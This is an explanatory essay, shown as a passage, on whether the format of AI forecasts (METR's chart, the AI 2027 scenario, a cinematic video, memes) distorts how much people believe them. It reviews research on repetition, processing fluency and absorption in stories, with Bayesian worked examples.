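# Does the presentation format of AI forecasts distort how much people believe them?

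## The question, and what would count as distortion

AI forecasts are claims about what artificial intelligence will be able to do, when, and with what consequences for work, security and human survival. Researchers usually base them on measurements, models and personal judgement, and publish them with a range of dates. Most people never see that version, and instead see a chart on social media, a story set two or three years ahead, a long video or a joke. Critics say these formats lead people to believe a forecast more firmly than its evidence warrants. The criticism applies as much to companies that promote AI with charts and staged demonstrations as to campaigners who warn about it with alarming stories.

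Psychologists have studied parts of this problem for decades, mostly with trivia statements, short stories and news headlines, and only recently with messages about AI. Their results are hard to apply without first defining distortion, because someone who believes a forecast more after watching a good video may have been swayed by its presentation or may have learned something from it.

### One forecast in five forms

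*Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025) estimates when a "superhuman coder" will arrive, meaning an AI system that can do every coding task that the top engineer at a leading AI company does, much faster and at much lower cost. Eli Lifland's median, the year by which he thought there was a 50% chance it would have arrived, was 2030, with an 80% range from 2026 to some time after 2050. Nikola Jurkovic's median was 2028, with a range from 2026 to 2040. Three professional forecasters from the firm FutureSearch reached a joint median of 2033. The full document also includes the forecast's conditions (no pandemic or nuclear war, no government slowdown), its formulas, a list of later corrections, and a warning that the result relies substantially on intuitive judgement.

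The same forecast exists as a chart. Part of it extends a trend measured by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. METR plots the length of the software tasks that AI systems can complete, measured by the time a skilled person needs. That length was doubling about every seven months at first and every three to four months more recently, according to The Star's *How do you measure an AI boom?* (2026), a reprinted New York Times report. The forecast also exists as a story with dates, *AI 2027*, in which the superhuman coder arrives in 2027. The careers nonprofit 80,000 Hours made a cinematic video version that runs more than half an hour, which it introduces in *The AI 2027 scenario and what it means*. A meme version might be a screenshot of METR's curve with a caption, or just the words "AGI by 2027". AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is a loose term for AI at human level.

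When people turn a forecast document into a meme, they change several things at once, and only some of those changes are to the format. A few definitions help to separate the changes.

- Credence is how probable a person takes a claim to be, from 0 to 100%.
- A forecast is a claim about the future with a probability, or a range of dates, attached.
- A scenario is one detailed, dated story of how the future could go, which need not be the likeliest.
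- Format is everything in the presentation of a forecast that could change while its claims and evidence stay the same. A format effect is the change in an audience's belief that format alone causes.
- Evidence quality is how strongly the data and arguments behind a forecast support it.

*AI 2027* is a scenario, and its authors considered its specific details uncertain. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), a podcast interview, Lifland recalls that the team gave perhaps 10% or 20% to the particular goal that the AI in the story acquires, and adds that "anything you say individually will be unlikely". A comment in *Comments on AI 2027* explains that 2027 was roughly each author's modal, or single most likely, year, and that each gave at least about 20% to a superhuman coder by then. A mode can fall well before a median when the possible dates extend into later decades, as they do here.

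By these definitions, someone who replaces "2026 to after 2050" with "2027" has changed the claim. If readers come away surer, it is because they believed a more confident statement. That is a fault in the conversion and isn't evidence about the power of stories. A conversion may change a forecast's length, vocabulary, order, pictures and pace, and may add an invented example that the audience can recognise as such. It must keep the probability, the conditions and the main reasons for doubt. METR (2026), for instance, calls speculation about AI that can do months-long or years-long tasks "fraught", partly because every task in its collection is self-contained, while most long human projects need collaboration. A screenshot of the curve leaves out both the warning and the reason for it. Promoters of AI make similar cuts. In *The “AI 2027” Scenario*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus describes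 a Google demonstration of its voice assistant Project Astra in which "research prototype" and "sequence shortened" flash past in fine print.

Wording and style can themselves carry information, which makes distortion harder to define. People rate a medical treatment better when told that 85% of patients survive than when told that 15% die, although the two statements are logically equivalent. Psychologists long treated this as plain irrationality. In *When and why framing effects are neither errors nor mistakes*, McKenzie, Sher and colleagues (2025) argue that logical equivalence is too weak a test. Speakers tend to choose one wording over the other in particular circumstances, so a listener can learn something from the choice and may be reasoning well in responding to it. McKenzie and his colleagues instead propose a test of *information* equivalence, under which neither version gives the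 audience anything relevant that the other lacks.

Most formats for an AI forecast convey something beyond the forecast itself. Viewers of a professionally made film can infer that somebody thought the forecast was worth spending a lot of money on, and readers of a page of equations can infer that somebody did some modelling. Either fact could bear on whether the forecast is true, if only weakly, so a difference in belief between the two groups does not by itself show that anyone has made a mistake.

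### Five outcomes that people run together

When people say that a forecast "landed", they may mean that it got attention, was remembered, changed how likely people thought the predicted outcome was, made the danger feel close, or won support for a policy. These effects are less closely linked than the word suggests.

Attention is the easiest effect to count and the least informative. 80,000 Hours (2025) reported millions of views for its video but acknowledged having no good data on who was watching or whether the video changed what they did. Memory can also mislead, because people can remember a detail but forget whether it was a forecast or part of a story. When the AI Futures Project, the nonprofit that published *AI 2027*, released a newer model with later dates, one reader wrote that the change from 2027 to 2031 had made them trust the team less. One of the forecasters replied that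 their medians had been later than 2027 from the start. The reader seems to have remembered the year in the story as the forecast.

Credence is hard to measure. Laboratory studies usually ask people to rate how true a statement is, on a scale of perhaps six points. *Illusory implications*, a study of how passing exposure to ideas affects belief, describes a family of theories on which exposure raises these ratings by making a statement feel easy or familiar, without changing the underlying belief. Nor does a rating of 5 out of 6 for "AI will replace most programmers by 2030" tell us at what odds the person would bet on it. A small rise in truth ratings may therefore overstate the change in credence, or occur when credence has not changed at all.

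People can become more worried about an outcome without thinking it more likely. In Reboot's podcast conversation *The Future is Constructed, Not Predicted*, Saffron Huang, who works on the societal impacts of AI, mentions a friend in AI safety who found *AI 2027* depressing. The friend had presumably thought hard about the danger already, so the story may have made that future feel nearer without changing how probable it seemed.

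Support for a policy is even further removed from belief, because people with the same credence can support opposite policies. Marcus thinks *AI 2027* was meant to slow the race to build powerful AI, but argues that it speeds the race up by helping AI companies raise money and by encouraging hawks in Washington and Beijing. People also don't reliably act on their beliefs. *Changing beliefs or changing behavior?*, a review of research on misinformation, cites a synthesis of meta-analyses in which the average correlation between belief and behaviour was 0.17, so belief accounted for about 3% of the variation in behaviour. People can also act on a story without believing it, as when investors sell because other investors seem likely to. Bloomberg's *Wall Street Doesn’t Know What to Think About AI Anymore* (2026) attributed part of a market dip to Citrini Research's *The 2028 Global Intelligence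 Crisis*, a memo that describes itself as "a scenario, not a prediction".

Of the five outcomes, only credence can be judged directly against the evidence. There is no right number of views, and whether someone worries too much depends on how probable the feared event is. Distortion therefore means distortion of credence, and the other four outcomes count as evidence about it only when someone has shown a link to credence.

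### How far a belief should move

The usual standard for changing a credence is Bayes' theorem, which is simplest in terms of odds:

odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the evidence would be if the claim were true than if it were false. Evidence that is equally probable either way has a ratio of 1 and should not change how much anyone believes the claim.

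Suppose a viewer gives a forecast a 10% chance of coming true, which is odds of 1 to 9. She then hears an expert endorse it. Experts like this one are three times as likely to endorse a forecast that will come true as one that will fail, so her odds should triple to 3 to 9, or 25%. If she instead hears the same endorsement in a polished video and ends at 40%, her odds have risen to 6 to 9, a factor of 6. The endorsement accounts for a factor of 3, and the remaining factor of 2 came from the polish.

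Whether the extra factor is a mistake depends on how often true and false forecasts with equal expert backing get a polished video. If 20% of those that come true get one and only 10% of those that fail do, polish has a likelihood ratio of 2 and 40% is the right answer. If true and false forecasts get one equally often, she should have stopped at 25%. If producers spend most on forecasts whose data are unconvincing on their own, so that polish is half as common among true forecasts as among false ones, she should have ended at about 14%.

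Reber and Unkelbach (2010), in *The Epistemic Status of Processing Fluency as Source for Judgments of Truth*, use Bayes' theorem to defend people's tendency to judge a statement true when it is easy to process, which looks like a bias. They show that ease is a reliable cue to truth if most of the statements a person has met are true. That condition is plausible for everyday remarks, such as where the station is, but far less secure for predictions about advanced AI. Most of those predictions have not yet come due, and they reach people because somebody wanted attention for them. Nobody has counted how often polished AI forecasts come true compared with plain ones. Until someone does, a likelihood ratio close to 1 is the sensible default, and a viewer who doubles her odds because of the lighting is assuming, without evidence, that polished forecasts come true more often.

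People can also become too confident in a forecast by counting the same evidence more than once, even if the presentation is unpolished. A person might see METR's chart in March, read a story that relies on it in April and watch a film of the story in July. If she gives each a likelihood ratio of 3 and treats them as independent, her odds rise by a factor of 27 and her credence goes from 10% to 75%. But much of the evidence in all three is the same trend line, which she should count only once.

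None of this justifies ignoring a flawed presentation. In *Against the METR graph*, Nathan Witkin argues that METR's chart is beyond repair because the human completion times behind it came from a small group, drawn largely from the staff's own contacts, who earned more the longer they took. A reader replied beneath the article that the graph plainly contains some signal, so the useful question is how far to update, and the correct amount "is not zero". The reader has the stronger argument. Bad sampling lowers the likelihood ratio towards 1, but dismissing the chart altogether is justified only if the ratio is exactly 1.

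### Two ways for a format to mislead

A format might raise belief in everything it touches, or it might blur the difference between good forecasts and bad ones. One equation covers both:

belief = a + b(evidence) + c(format) + d(evidence × format)

The terms fit the Bayesian example exactly if belief is the natural logarithm of the odds and evidence is the natural logarithm of the likelihood ratio. Format is 0 for a plain version and 1 for a polished one. *a* is the person's starting belief, and *b* is how strongly they respond to evidence in the plain version, which is 1 for a perfect Bayesian. For the viewer above, *a* is −2.20 (a probability of 10%), the expert adds 1.10 and the polish adds 0.69, for a total of −0.41 (40%).

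The term *c* is the level effect, in which format raises belief by the same amount whatever the evidence. *Processing of veracity cues* describes a nearly pure case from Reber and Schwarz, who showed people true and false statements in either black or hard-to-read yellow on a white background. Participants judged the yellow statements true about half the time, which is chance level, and the black ones true more often, whether or not they were true.

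The term *d* is the sensitivity effect. With the polished version, a person's response to evidence is *b* + *d*, so a negative *d* makes them worse at telling strong evidence from weak. The table shows invented cases for a person who starts at 10%. One forecast has no evidence behind it (a likelihood ratio of 1) and the other has strong evidence (a ratio of 9).

| Version and effect | c | d | Credence, no evidence | Credence, strong evidence |
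|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain version | 0 | 0 | 10% | 50% |
| Polished, level effect only | 0.69 | 0 | 18% | 67% |
| Polished, sensitivity effect only | 0 | −0.5 | 10% | 25% |
| Polished, both effects | 1.10 | −0.5 | 25% | 50% |

In the bottom row, polish raises belief in the weakly supported forecast from 10% to 25% but leaves belief in the well-supported one at 50%, the level the evidence justifies. A researcher who tested only the well-supported forecast would report that format has no effect. Separating *c* from *d* takes at least four groups of people, one for each combination of strong or weak evidence and plain or polished format, so a study that compares one film with one article cannot do it. The choice of scale can also mislead. In the second row, format has the same effect on the log odds of both forecasts, but it adds 8 percentage points to one and 17 to the other, and a researcher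 working in percentages could mistake that difference for a change in sensitivity.

*d* could also be positive. A format that lets readers click through from a claim to its source, or that puts the weakest assumption on the first screen, could make them better judges than a dense report would. A contributor to *AI 2027*, commenting in *Analyzing a critique of the AI 2027 timeline forecasts*, makes roughly this defence, saying the team tried to build something that would be compelling only if its claims were true. Huang, by contrast, found a smooth narrative in which she could hardly tell which claims rested on which research, which would make *d* negative for a reader like her. This disagreement could be tested by measuring *d*, but neither account includes a measurement.

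Misinformation researchers now make a similar distinction. *Psychological Inoculation for Credibility Assessment, Sharing Intention, and Discernment of Misinformation*, a review of attempts to forewarn people against false claims, notes that a warning may lower the credibility of all information. Researchers therefore now prefer to measure discernment, the gap between belief in true items and belief in false ones. *Prominent misinformation interventions reduce misperceptions but increase scepticism* reports survey experiments in the United States, Poland and Hong Kong in which fact-checks, media-literacy tips and news coverage of misinformation could make people more suspicious of both true and false information, an effect that corresponds to a negative *c* in the equation.

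### The charge, premise by premise

Marcus makes the accusation most bluntly, arguing that *AI 2027* persuades through narrative technique, not forecasting. He contrasts its thoughtful appendix, whose own forecasters allow for dates beyond 2050, with a main text written like a thriller. Witkin makes a related complaint about a format with no drama. He thinks METR's chart won over experts because it lent "a sheen of rigor" to a story they already accepted. The full accusation has four premises.

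1. Formats move credence.
2. They do so apart from the evidence, so that two versions with the same claims and the same support leave people with different credences.
3. The movement is unreasonable, because the format says nothing about whether the forecast is true.
4. The movement takes people further from the truth.

A format effect requires only the first two. Distortion of an individual's reasoning also requires the third, and harm to the accuracy of public belief requires the fourth.

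Presentation format probably affects belief in general, but the effect of any particular format is uncertain. *Perceived truth of statements and simulated social media postings* reports an experiment in which people judged statements from experts, laypeople or unknown sources, some shown with a picture that gave no evidence for them. The source changed people's truth ratings, but the picture did not. Other relevant evidence comes from research on ease of reading, repetition, absorption in stories, video and humour, and from the few experiments that used messages about AI risk.

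We can tell whether a format changes belief apart from the evidence only if the versions being compared match closely in content, and outside the laboratory they rarely do. The 80,000 Hours video includes expert interviews and some counterarguments, so a viewer whose credence rises may be responding to testimony. Charts drop caveats, and stories add events. The useful studies are those that held the claims fixed and varied only how they were presented. Research on scenario detail and stated uncertainty matters most here, because detail and error bars are partly format and partly content.

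People who allege distortion most often skip the third premise. Some cues that look like decoration are evidence. *AI 2027* advertises its forecasters' track record, and a good record is a sound reason to take a forecast more seriously, though it supports the forecast as a whole much more than any single scene. Production values are much weaker evidence, for the reasons given in the Bayesian example. Research on source credibility and ease of processing bears on this premise. So does research on labels, because viewers who keep the same credence after being clearly told that the story is invented were probably already reasoning differently from those who lower it.

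The last premise requires comparing beliefs with the truth, which is not yet known for most AI forecasts. Informed opinion also varies widely. In The Star's 2026 report, researchers at METR put the chance that an "intelligence explosion", in which AI rapidly improves itself, would begin that year at anywhere from under 1% to around 10%. Someone whom a video moves from 2% to 8% is still within the range of these researchers' estimates. Even without knowing the future, experimenters can establish whether people's beliefs track the strength of the evidence they are shown.

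Audiences may also start out believing AI forecasts too little, although the premise assumes they start out credulous or roughly right. In *Spotting false news and doubting true news*, a meta-analysis covering 194,438 participants in 40 countries, people told true news from false quite well, by 1.12 standard deviations (SD, the usual spread of answers in a group, where 0.2 is a small difference and 0.8 a large one). They erred towards doubt, and were better at rejecting false items than at accepting true ones by 0.32 SD. AI forecasts may meet the same reluctance. The Star's *This AI forecast predicts storms ahead* (2025), a column from the New York Times, said that the AI tools of the day could barely order a burrito without getting stuck. A reader who judged the next year's AI by those tools would have badly underestimated it. A plain format can also leave belief too low if people stop reading.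 A venture investor wrote to the AI Futures Project that well-educated friends gave up on its work at once because of the acronyms.

A second viewer starts at 2%, where a well-informed person would start at 10%. The expert's endorsement should bring the well-informed person to 25%, but it brings this viewer only to about 6%. If polish then doubles her odds, she ends near 11%, which is closer to 25% than the 6% she would have reached with a plain version, though the improvement has nothing to do with the evidence. The same polish on a forecast with no evidence behind it would take her from 2% to about 4%. Whether polish helps her overall depends on how many of the polished forecasts she sees deserve belief.

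## Ease of reading, polish and repetition

The best evidence that presentation alone can change belief comes from research on processing fluency, which is how easily a message is seen, read or understood. Psychologists usually raise fluency by repeating a statement or making it easier to see or hear. Both make people more inclined to say the statement is true, though neither is evidence that it is. Repetition has a much larger effect, and it matters for AI forecasts because most people who have heard of one have heard of it several times.

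### From ease to belief

The usual explanation is that something such as sharp print, a rhyme or an earlier encounter with the same words makes a message easier to process, and that people feel this ease without knowing where it came from and take it as a sign of truth. Reber and Unkelbach note that people can sense how easily they processed a message but cannot separate the part due to clear print from the part due to having seen it before. Someone who scrolls past "AI will write most software by 2028" for the fourth time reads it faster than she did the first time, and it feels right, although she has learned nothing new about software.

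People may also believe a repeated claim more because they remember hearing it and conclude that several people must believe it. But the effect also appears in people who do not recognise the statement, so deliberate reasoning can't fully explain it.

*Cognitive processes underlying the repetition-based truth effect* modelled response times and found that people read repeated questions faster, leaned towards answering "true", and seemed to gather support for that answer more quickly. "Ease" may therefore involve several processes. In *Systematic review and meta-analysis of the evidence for an illusory truth effect*, Ye, Attali and colleagues (2026) describe both the usual theory and a rival one, which holds that repetition strengthens the links in memory between the ideas in a statement, and that people judge well-connected ideas to be true. If the rival theory is right, repeating the same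 words in conflicting claims should not make any of them more believable, because the repeated versions have to agree.

### What repetition does

Hasher, Goldstein and Toppino (1977), in *Frequency and the conference of referential validity*, first demonstrated the illusory truth effect, the tendency to rate a statement as truer if one has encountered it before. On three occasions, two weeks apart, students rated a list of 60 plausible statements about politics, sports and the arts that few of them were likely to know. Twenty statements appeared on every list and the other forty were new each time. The average rating of the repeated statements rose from 4.2 to 4.6 to 4.7 on a seven-point scale, according to the encyclopaedia entry *Illusory truth effect*, while ratings of the new ones stayed level. Ratings of repeated statements rose whether the statements were true or false.

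Most of that rise came with the second exposure, and later studies with many more repetitions found the same pattern. In *The effects of repetition frequency on the illusory truth effect*, people saw trivia statements up to 27 times and rated their truth a week later. Ratings kept rising with the number of exposures, but the largest increase was from the first to the second. *The effects of repetition on belief in naturalistic settings* found the same pattern when people encountered statements up to 16 times in daily life. If forecasts behave like trivia, showing a chart twice to many people would increase overall belief in it more than showing it many times to a few.

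Fazio, Brashier and colleagues (2015), in *Knowledge does not protect against illusory truth*, found that repeating a statement raised its truth ratings even among people who knew better. They established what people knew from published norms and a quiz each participant took afterwards. Psychologists had long assumed that repetition could not persuade people of something they knew to be false, such as that the Atlantic is the largest ocean. The researchers proposed that people sometimes judge a statement by how easy it is to process, even when they have the right answer in memory. *Rethinking Knowledge’s Impact on the Illusory Truth Effect* (2025) disputes that explanation. The older data fit equally well with a model in which people consult their knowledge first and rely on ease only when it fails, and two new experiments designed to tell the models apart favoured this one. The dispute matters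 less for forecasts, because nobody has the answer in memory. But if the newer model is right, people who know how METR's chart was made have relevant knowledge to consult before relying on ease, unlike casual readers.

Pennycook, Cannon and Rand (2018), in *Prior Exposure Increases Perceived Accuracy of Fake News*, moved from trivia to claims that most people find hard to believe. Their 949 participants saw six real and six invented political headlines, laid out as Facebook posts, and said whether they would share each one. After about a minute of other questions, they rated the accuracy of those twelve headlines and twelve new ones on a four-point scale. The average rating for invented headlines was 1.65 when new and 1.77 when seen before, a difference of 0.25 SD. The shift is small, but the number of people who rated the invented headlines as accurate overall rose from 38 to 73. Repetition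 also raised ratings for headlines that went against a participant's politics, and in a further experiment the effect was still there a week later.

Repetition raised belief in real headlines about as much as in invented ones, so people were no worse at telling them apart. In the earlier equation, repetition changed *c* but not *d*. Ye and colleagues likewise found no reliable difference in the effect of repetition between true and false statements across the literature. Repetition therefore probably raises belief in sound and unsound forecasts about equally.

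Repetition has less effect on statements that nobody believes. In another experiment by Pennycook and colleagues, four absurd statements, such as "The earth is a perfect square", were rated 1.11 out of 6 on average when new and 1.13 when repeated. Later experimenters who used a 100-point scale and five exposures did detect a rise for claims such as that elephants run faster than cheetahs. Both results are consistent with repetition multiplying the odds a person gives a claim by a constant factor, because doubling the odds of something a person puts at 0.1% only brings it to 0.2%. Repeating a forecast of human extinction by AI will therefore hardly move a reader who thinks it absurd, but it may considerably move one who has no idea how likely it is.

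The effect also appears outside the laboratory. Lyons (2023) used three nationally representative American surveys in which people rated real political headlines twice, about two weeks apart. People rated repeated headlines as more accurate, and the increase was largest among those over 60, though the age differences were quite small. Higher accuracy ratings did not always change what people intended to do. In *Measuring the effects of misinformation exposure and beliefs on behavioural intentions*, people who saw anti-vaccine headlines several times rated them 0.33 SD more accurate than people who saw them once, but were no less willing to be vaccinated.

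### How large the effect is

*The truth about the truth* (Dechêne, Stahl and colleagues, 2010) pooled 51 studies published up to 2006. People rated repeated statements about 0.5 SD truer than new ones, and about 0.4 SD truer than they had rated the same statements the first time. Pooled estimates can be too high because journals prefer positive results. *A reproducible systematic map of research on the illusory truth effect* (Henderson, Westwood and Simons, 2021) found that 96% of studies in the field had reported a significant effect. Ye and colleagues corrected for the tendency of small studies to report large effects, and estimated 0.37 SD across 182 studies and 31,184 participants.

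Multiplying an effect in SDs by π/√3, about 1.81, roughly converts it to a change in log odds. An effect of 0.37 SD becomes 0.67, which nearly doubles the odds. The last column of the table applies this conversion to a person who starts at 10%. The conversion probably overstates the change in credence, because people can rate a claim as truer without changing the odds at which they would bet on it.

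| Repetition effect in Ye and colleagues | SD (95% interval) | 10% would become |
|---|---|---|
| All studies | 0.37 (0.30 to 0.44) | 18% |
| Trivia and other plain statements | 0.41 (0.33 to 0.48) | 19% |
| Opinions and marketing claims | 0.47 (0.20 to 0.73) | 21% |
| News headlines | 0.17 (0.01 to 0.34) | 13% |
| Read or heard passively at first | 0.47 (0.34 to 0.60) | 21% |
| Judged for truth at first | 0.10 (−0.03 to 0.23) | 12% |
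| Rated more than a week later | 0.25 (0.06 to 0.44) | 15% |

The rows come from different sets of studies, which vary in more than the feature named, and the figure for opinions and marketing rests on only 12 estimates. The contrast between passive reading and judging for truth is better supported, because experiments have produced it directly. In *An initial accuracy focus reduces the effect of prior exposure*, one group first rated headlines for interest and another rated them for truthfulness. Later, only the first group judged those headlines more accurate than new ones. The protection from rating truthfulness first seems to be short-lived, and Ye and colleagues put its limit at roughly two days.

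Most people meet an AI forecast in something like the first group's frame of mind, wondering whether it is interesting, alarming or worth sending to a friend. Repetition therefore does most to make a forecast seem true in the conditions in which forecasts spread. It may also affect how sure people are. Stump, Voss and Rummel (2024), in *The illusory certainty*, found that people are more confident in their judgements of repeated statements, whether or not the statements are true. That extra confidence could do as much damage as a higher probability when a forecast is published with a range of dates.

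### Polish

If ease of reading produces belief, clear print should increase belief even without repetition. Reber and Schwarz (1999), in *Effects of perceptual fluency on judgments of truth*, tested this on 229 students with 32 statements of the form "Osorno is in Chile", half of them about well-known cities. Some statements appeared in blue or red, which stand out on a white screen, and others in green, yellow or light blue, which stand out less. (This is the experiment mentioned earlier; the black and yellow in that account are a later simplification of the colours.) The more visible colours raised belief by about 0.13 SD, roughly a third of the effect of repetition. An increase of 0.13 SD would take a credence of 10% to about 12%.

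The evidence on other kinds of polish is more mixed. People judged the rhyming aphorism "Birds of a feather flock together" more accurate than a version ending in "conjointly". *Metacognitive experiences as information* (Schwarz, Jalbert and colleagues, 2021) lists legible handwriting, readable fonts, a familiar accent and clear sound among the things that make a message easier to take in. It cites work by Eryn Newman and Norbert Schwarz, who found that people rated the same scientist's talk less favourably when the sound quality was poor. This is the closest laboratory parallel to a well-produced interview about AI risk or a company's launch event, but people can think better of a speaker without giving a particular claim a higher probability.

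Newman and other colleagues also found that photographs can raise belief in a claim without giving any evidence for it. For instance, a picture of a nut is no evidence for a claim about its botanical family. The explanation is again ease, since the picture helps people imagine what the claim is about. However, as the last section mentioned, *Perceived truth of statements and simulated social media postings* found that pictures had no effect on belief in either plain statements or headlines, though repetition raised belief in the same experiments regardless of the source. A claim that a stock image of a robot makes a forecast more convincing would therefore rest on mixed evidence.

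Several related findings have failed to replicate. Attempts to repeat the well-known finding that a hard-to-read font makes people reason more carefully showed no such benefit. In a doctoral thesis, Henderson tried to replicate the finding that concretely worded statements seem truer than abstract ones, and saw no effect large enough to matter in two experiments. These failures are evidence against assuming that every pleasant feature of a message makes people believe it more. The effect of repetition has held up in hundreds of tests, while polish has only a few small results, some of which have not held up.

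The effect of polish also depends on what surrounds it. Reber and Unkelbach describe experiments in which a clear statement gained the most credibility when it followed a run of less clear ones, so that its ease came as a surprise. A cinematic forecast might have stood out more when other forecasts were PDFs than it does in a feed where everything is well produced. Nobody has tested this with forecasts, but it is a reason to doubt that high production values add a fixed amount of belief.

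### When people discount ease

People can learn within one session to treat ease of reading as a sign that a statement is false. In a study by Christian Unkelbach, which Reber and Unkelbach recount, participants first saw statements whose truth they knew. For one group, the easy-to-read statements were all true and the hard-to-read ones all false, and for another group it was the reverse. Both groups then judged obscure statements. The first group showed the usual preference for clear print, while the second more often accepted the hard-to-read statements. The second group also applied what they had learned to repeated statements.

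People also discount a feeling when they can see what caused it. When they compare the populations of two cities, they tend to guess that the one whose name they recognise is larger, which is often right. They stop relying on recognition for a place like Chernobyl, because they know they recognise it for a reason other than its size. A viewer who thinks a film feels convincing because it is beautifully made could correct for polish in the same way.

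Familiarity is harder to correct for than visual clarity. Silva, Garcia-Marques and Mello (2016) tried to teach people that ease of processing signals falsehood, using either repetition or colour contrast to create the ease. People learned this less well with repetition, perhaps because repeated statements also bring back memories, which clear print does not. An audience could plausibly learn to distrust slick AI videos, from campaigners and companies alike, while still believing the claims it has heard in them most often. Forgetting adds to the problem, since people may forget where they heard a claim before they forget the claim.

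### Is ease a fair cue?

Reber and Unkelbach's defence of relying on ease starts from Bayes' theorem:

p(true | easy) = p(easy | true) × p(true) / [p(easy | true) × p(true) + p(easy | false) × p(false)]

They consider only statements that a person has met before, and assume that meeting a statement makes it equally easy to process whether it is true or false. In Bayes' theorem, p(easy | true) and p(easy) are then equal and cancel, which leaves p(true | easy) = p(true). If 90% of the statements a person has met are true, 90% of the easy ones are true as well. In one experiment people accepted about 60% of repeated statements. If 90% of such statements were true, someone who accepted 60% of them would be right 58% of the time, correctly accepting 54 in every hundred and correctly rejecting 4. She would be right 60% of the time if all the statements were true, and 40% if none were. Judging by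 ease is therefore right more than half the time whenever more than half of the statements she has met are true.

Once the two terms cancel, ease has a likelihood ratio of exactly 1, so a person has no reason to believe a statement more because it has become easy. The calculation shows only that she can reasonably believe most of the statements she has come across. Ease would be evidence of truth only if true statements were repeated more often than false ones.

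Reber and Unkelbach do argue for this second claim. The Great Pyramid has one true height and countless false ones, so unless a particular error becomes established, the true figure is the one people will hear most often. Speakers also generally try to say what they believe. *The Not So Illusory Truth Effect* adds a formal model in which raising one's belief in repeated statements improves accuracy if the source is credible but sometimes makes mistakes. Such a source is unlikely to make the same mistake twice, so hearing a claim again is some evidence that it was not a mistake.

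The pyramid argument doesn't apply to forecasts that people repeat because they are entertaining. It works because anyone with the right instruments can measure the pyramid, and people who repeat the wrong height run into people who know the right one. Nobody can measure the date at which AI will outperform the best programmers, and the date that people hear most is the one that makes the best story. Suppose sharers pass on 30% of the forecasts that will fail and only 10% of those that will come true, because a forecaster who ignores the evidence is freer to be dramatic. Hearing a forecast everywhere then has a likelihood ratio of one third, so a person who gave it a 10% chance should drop to below 4%. If sharers pass on both kinds at the same rate, she should stay at 10%. The average repetition effect would raise her to about 18% in either case.

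A person who hears a forecast five times has good reason to believe it more if five research groups each examined and endorsed it, but not if five accounts shared the same screenshot. The forecast feels about equally familiar in both cases.

Reber and Unkelbach exempt product marketing and political campaigns, where people repeat claims to persuade, from their defence of ease. Much public talk about AI falls under that exemption, including a chief executive repeatedly promising a cure for cancer or an activist repeatedly giving a date for catastrophe. The defence works best for claims that resemble the pyramid example, such as a model's score on a published test, where people can check and correct a false figure.

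### From trivia to claims about the future

Most of these experiments used trivia. Plain statements account for 309 of the 366 estimates that Ye and colleagues pooled. The range of materials has been widening, and *A psychometrics of individual differences in the truth effect* lists rumours, opinions, moral judgements, fake news, product claims and health information among those on which psychologists have found the effect. The list doesn't include forecasts, and no experiment seems to have repeated predictions about public events and measured how much people came to believe them.

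In the closest study, *Repeated simulation increases belief in the future occurrence of uncertain events* (Garcia Jimenez, Mazzoni and D'Argembeau, 2023), people imagined personal future events several times. All the events became more detailed and quicker to imagine, but belief that they would happen rose only for uncertain events, not for those people already expected or thought implausible. This agrees with the headline experiments, in which repetition increased belief most for claims that people were unsure about. However, the participants constructed the scenes themselves from lives they knew well, and imagining an event takes more effort than reading about one, so the result may apply more to stories and scenarios than to slogans.

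*That's just like, your opinion, man* found that repetition also increases belief in opinions, which resemble forecasts in that nobody can look up the answer. In *Repetition increases belief in climate-skeptical claims, even for climate science endorsers*, repetition raised belief in sceptical claims about the climate among people who accepted the science. Climate change is probably the closest match to AI risk among the topics studied so far, because it is a contested technical subject on which most people rely on others' expertise. If repetition can move people towards claims they are disposed to reject, it probably also affects people with no view about AI timelines.

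Repetition may raise belief in AI forecasts less than it does in trivia. It raises belief in headlines less than half as much as in plain statements, possibly because people are on their guard when they read social media posts. They may be just as wary of a confident date for the end of the world. Repetition also does not reliably raise belief in headlines phrased as questions, so "Will AI replace programmers by 2030?" may gain less from being seen again than the same prediction phrased as a statement. Repeating "there is a 20% chance of X" could make that probability seem more accurate without making X seem likelier, but the danger is greater when people repeat only "X".

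Unlike trivia, forecasts also change, because forecasters revise their dates as evidence comes in. In the experiments with simulated social media postings, people who had seen one statement were afterwards less inclined to believe a similar one that contradicted it. If the finding carries over to forecasts, people who have often heard "2027" will find "2031" a little less believable, however good the reasons for the change. This will most affect the forecasters who update most conscientiously.

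## Being absorbed in a story

Repetition works on single statements, but an AI forecast written as a story contains hundreds of sentences about events that follow from one another. Psychologists have a separate theory of how stories affect belief, based on absorption in the story, which they call narrative transportation. A transported reader gives the story her full attention, pictures its scenes and feels for its characters. The theory predicts that she will come away with beliefs that fit the story. Many experiments support some version of this, but most measured attitudes or support for a policy, and few asked people how probable they thought anything was.

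### Why absorption might change belief

Green and Brock (2000), in *The Role of Transportation in the Persuasiveness of Public Narratives*, set out the theory and a way to measure it. They took the idea from the psychologist Richard Gerrig, who compared reading to a journey in which the traveller loses touch with some facts about home and returns a little changed.

They proposed three ways in which this could alter beliefs. Absorbed readers may argue back less. Someone reading an editorial can check each claim against what she knows, but someone absorbed in a story would have to interrupt it to do so, and she doesn't want to. Vivid imagery may also make the events feel like personal experience, which shapes attitudes strongly. Finally, readers may grow fond of a character and give extra weight to what that character believes or suffers. Not every AI scenario can affect readers in all three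 ways. *AI 2027* mostly follows an invented company and its AI systems, so its readers have few people to become attached to.

Green and Appel (2024), in *Narrative Transportation*, describe a more moderate version of the theory, in which absorption rises and falls during a story and peaks at the suspenseful moments. In one experiment they review, the more absorbed viewers also thought more about themselves and the real world, which does not fit the idea that absorbed readers leave their own knowledge behind. They add that a reader whose own experience contradicts a story may become critical and stop being absorbed. A software engineer who reads that AI agents have replaced her team may therefore react differently from someone who has never written code.

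### The original experiments

On Green and Brock's scale, readers rate how far they agree with 15 statements, such as "I was mentally involved in the narrative while reading it", for a total score between 15 and 105. In their first experiment, 97 students read "Murder at the Mall", a nine-page true account of a psychiatric patient who stabs a little girl to death in a shopping centre. The students then answered questions about things the story implied. The two questions about frequency were how often someone in the United States dies in a stabbing and how often this happens at a mall in Ohio.

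The more absorbed half of the students thought stabbing deaths were more frequent than the less absorbed half did, by about 0.4 standard deviations (SD). The difference was about 0.3 SD in two more experiments, with 69 and 274 students, though in the smaller one it could have been due to chance. More absorbed readers also liked the victim and her sister more, and tended to agree more that the world is unjust.

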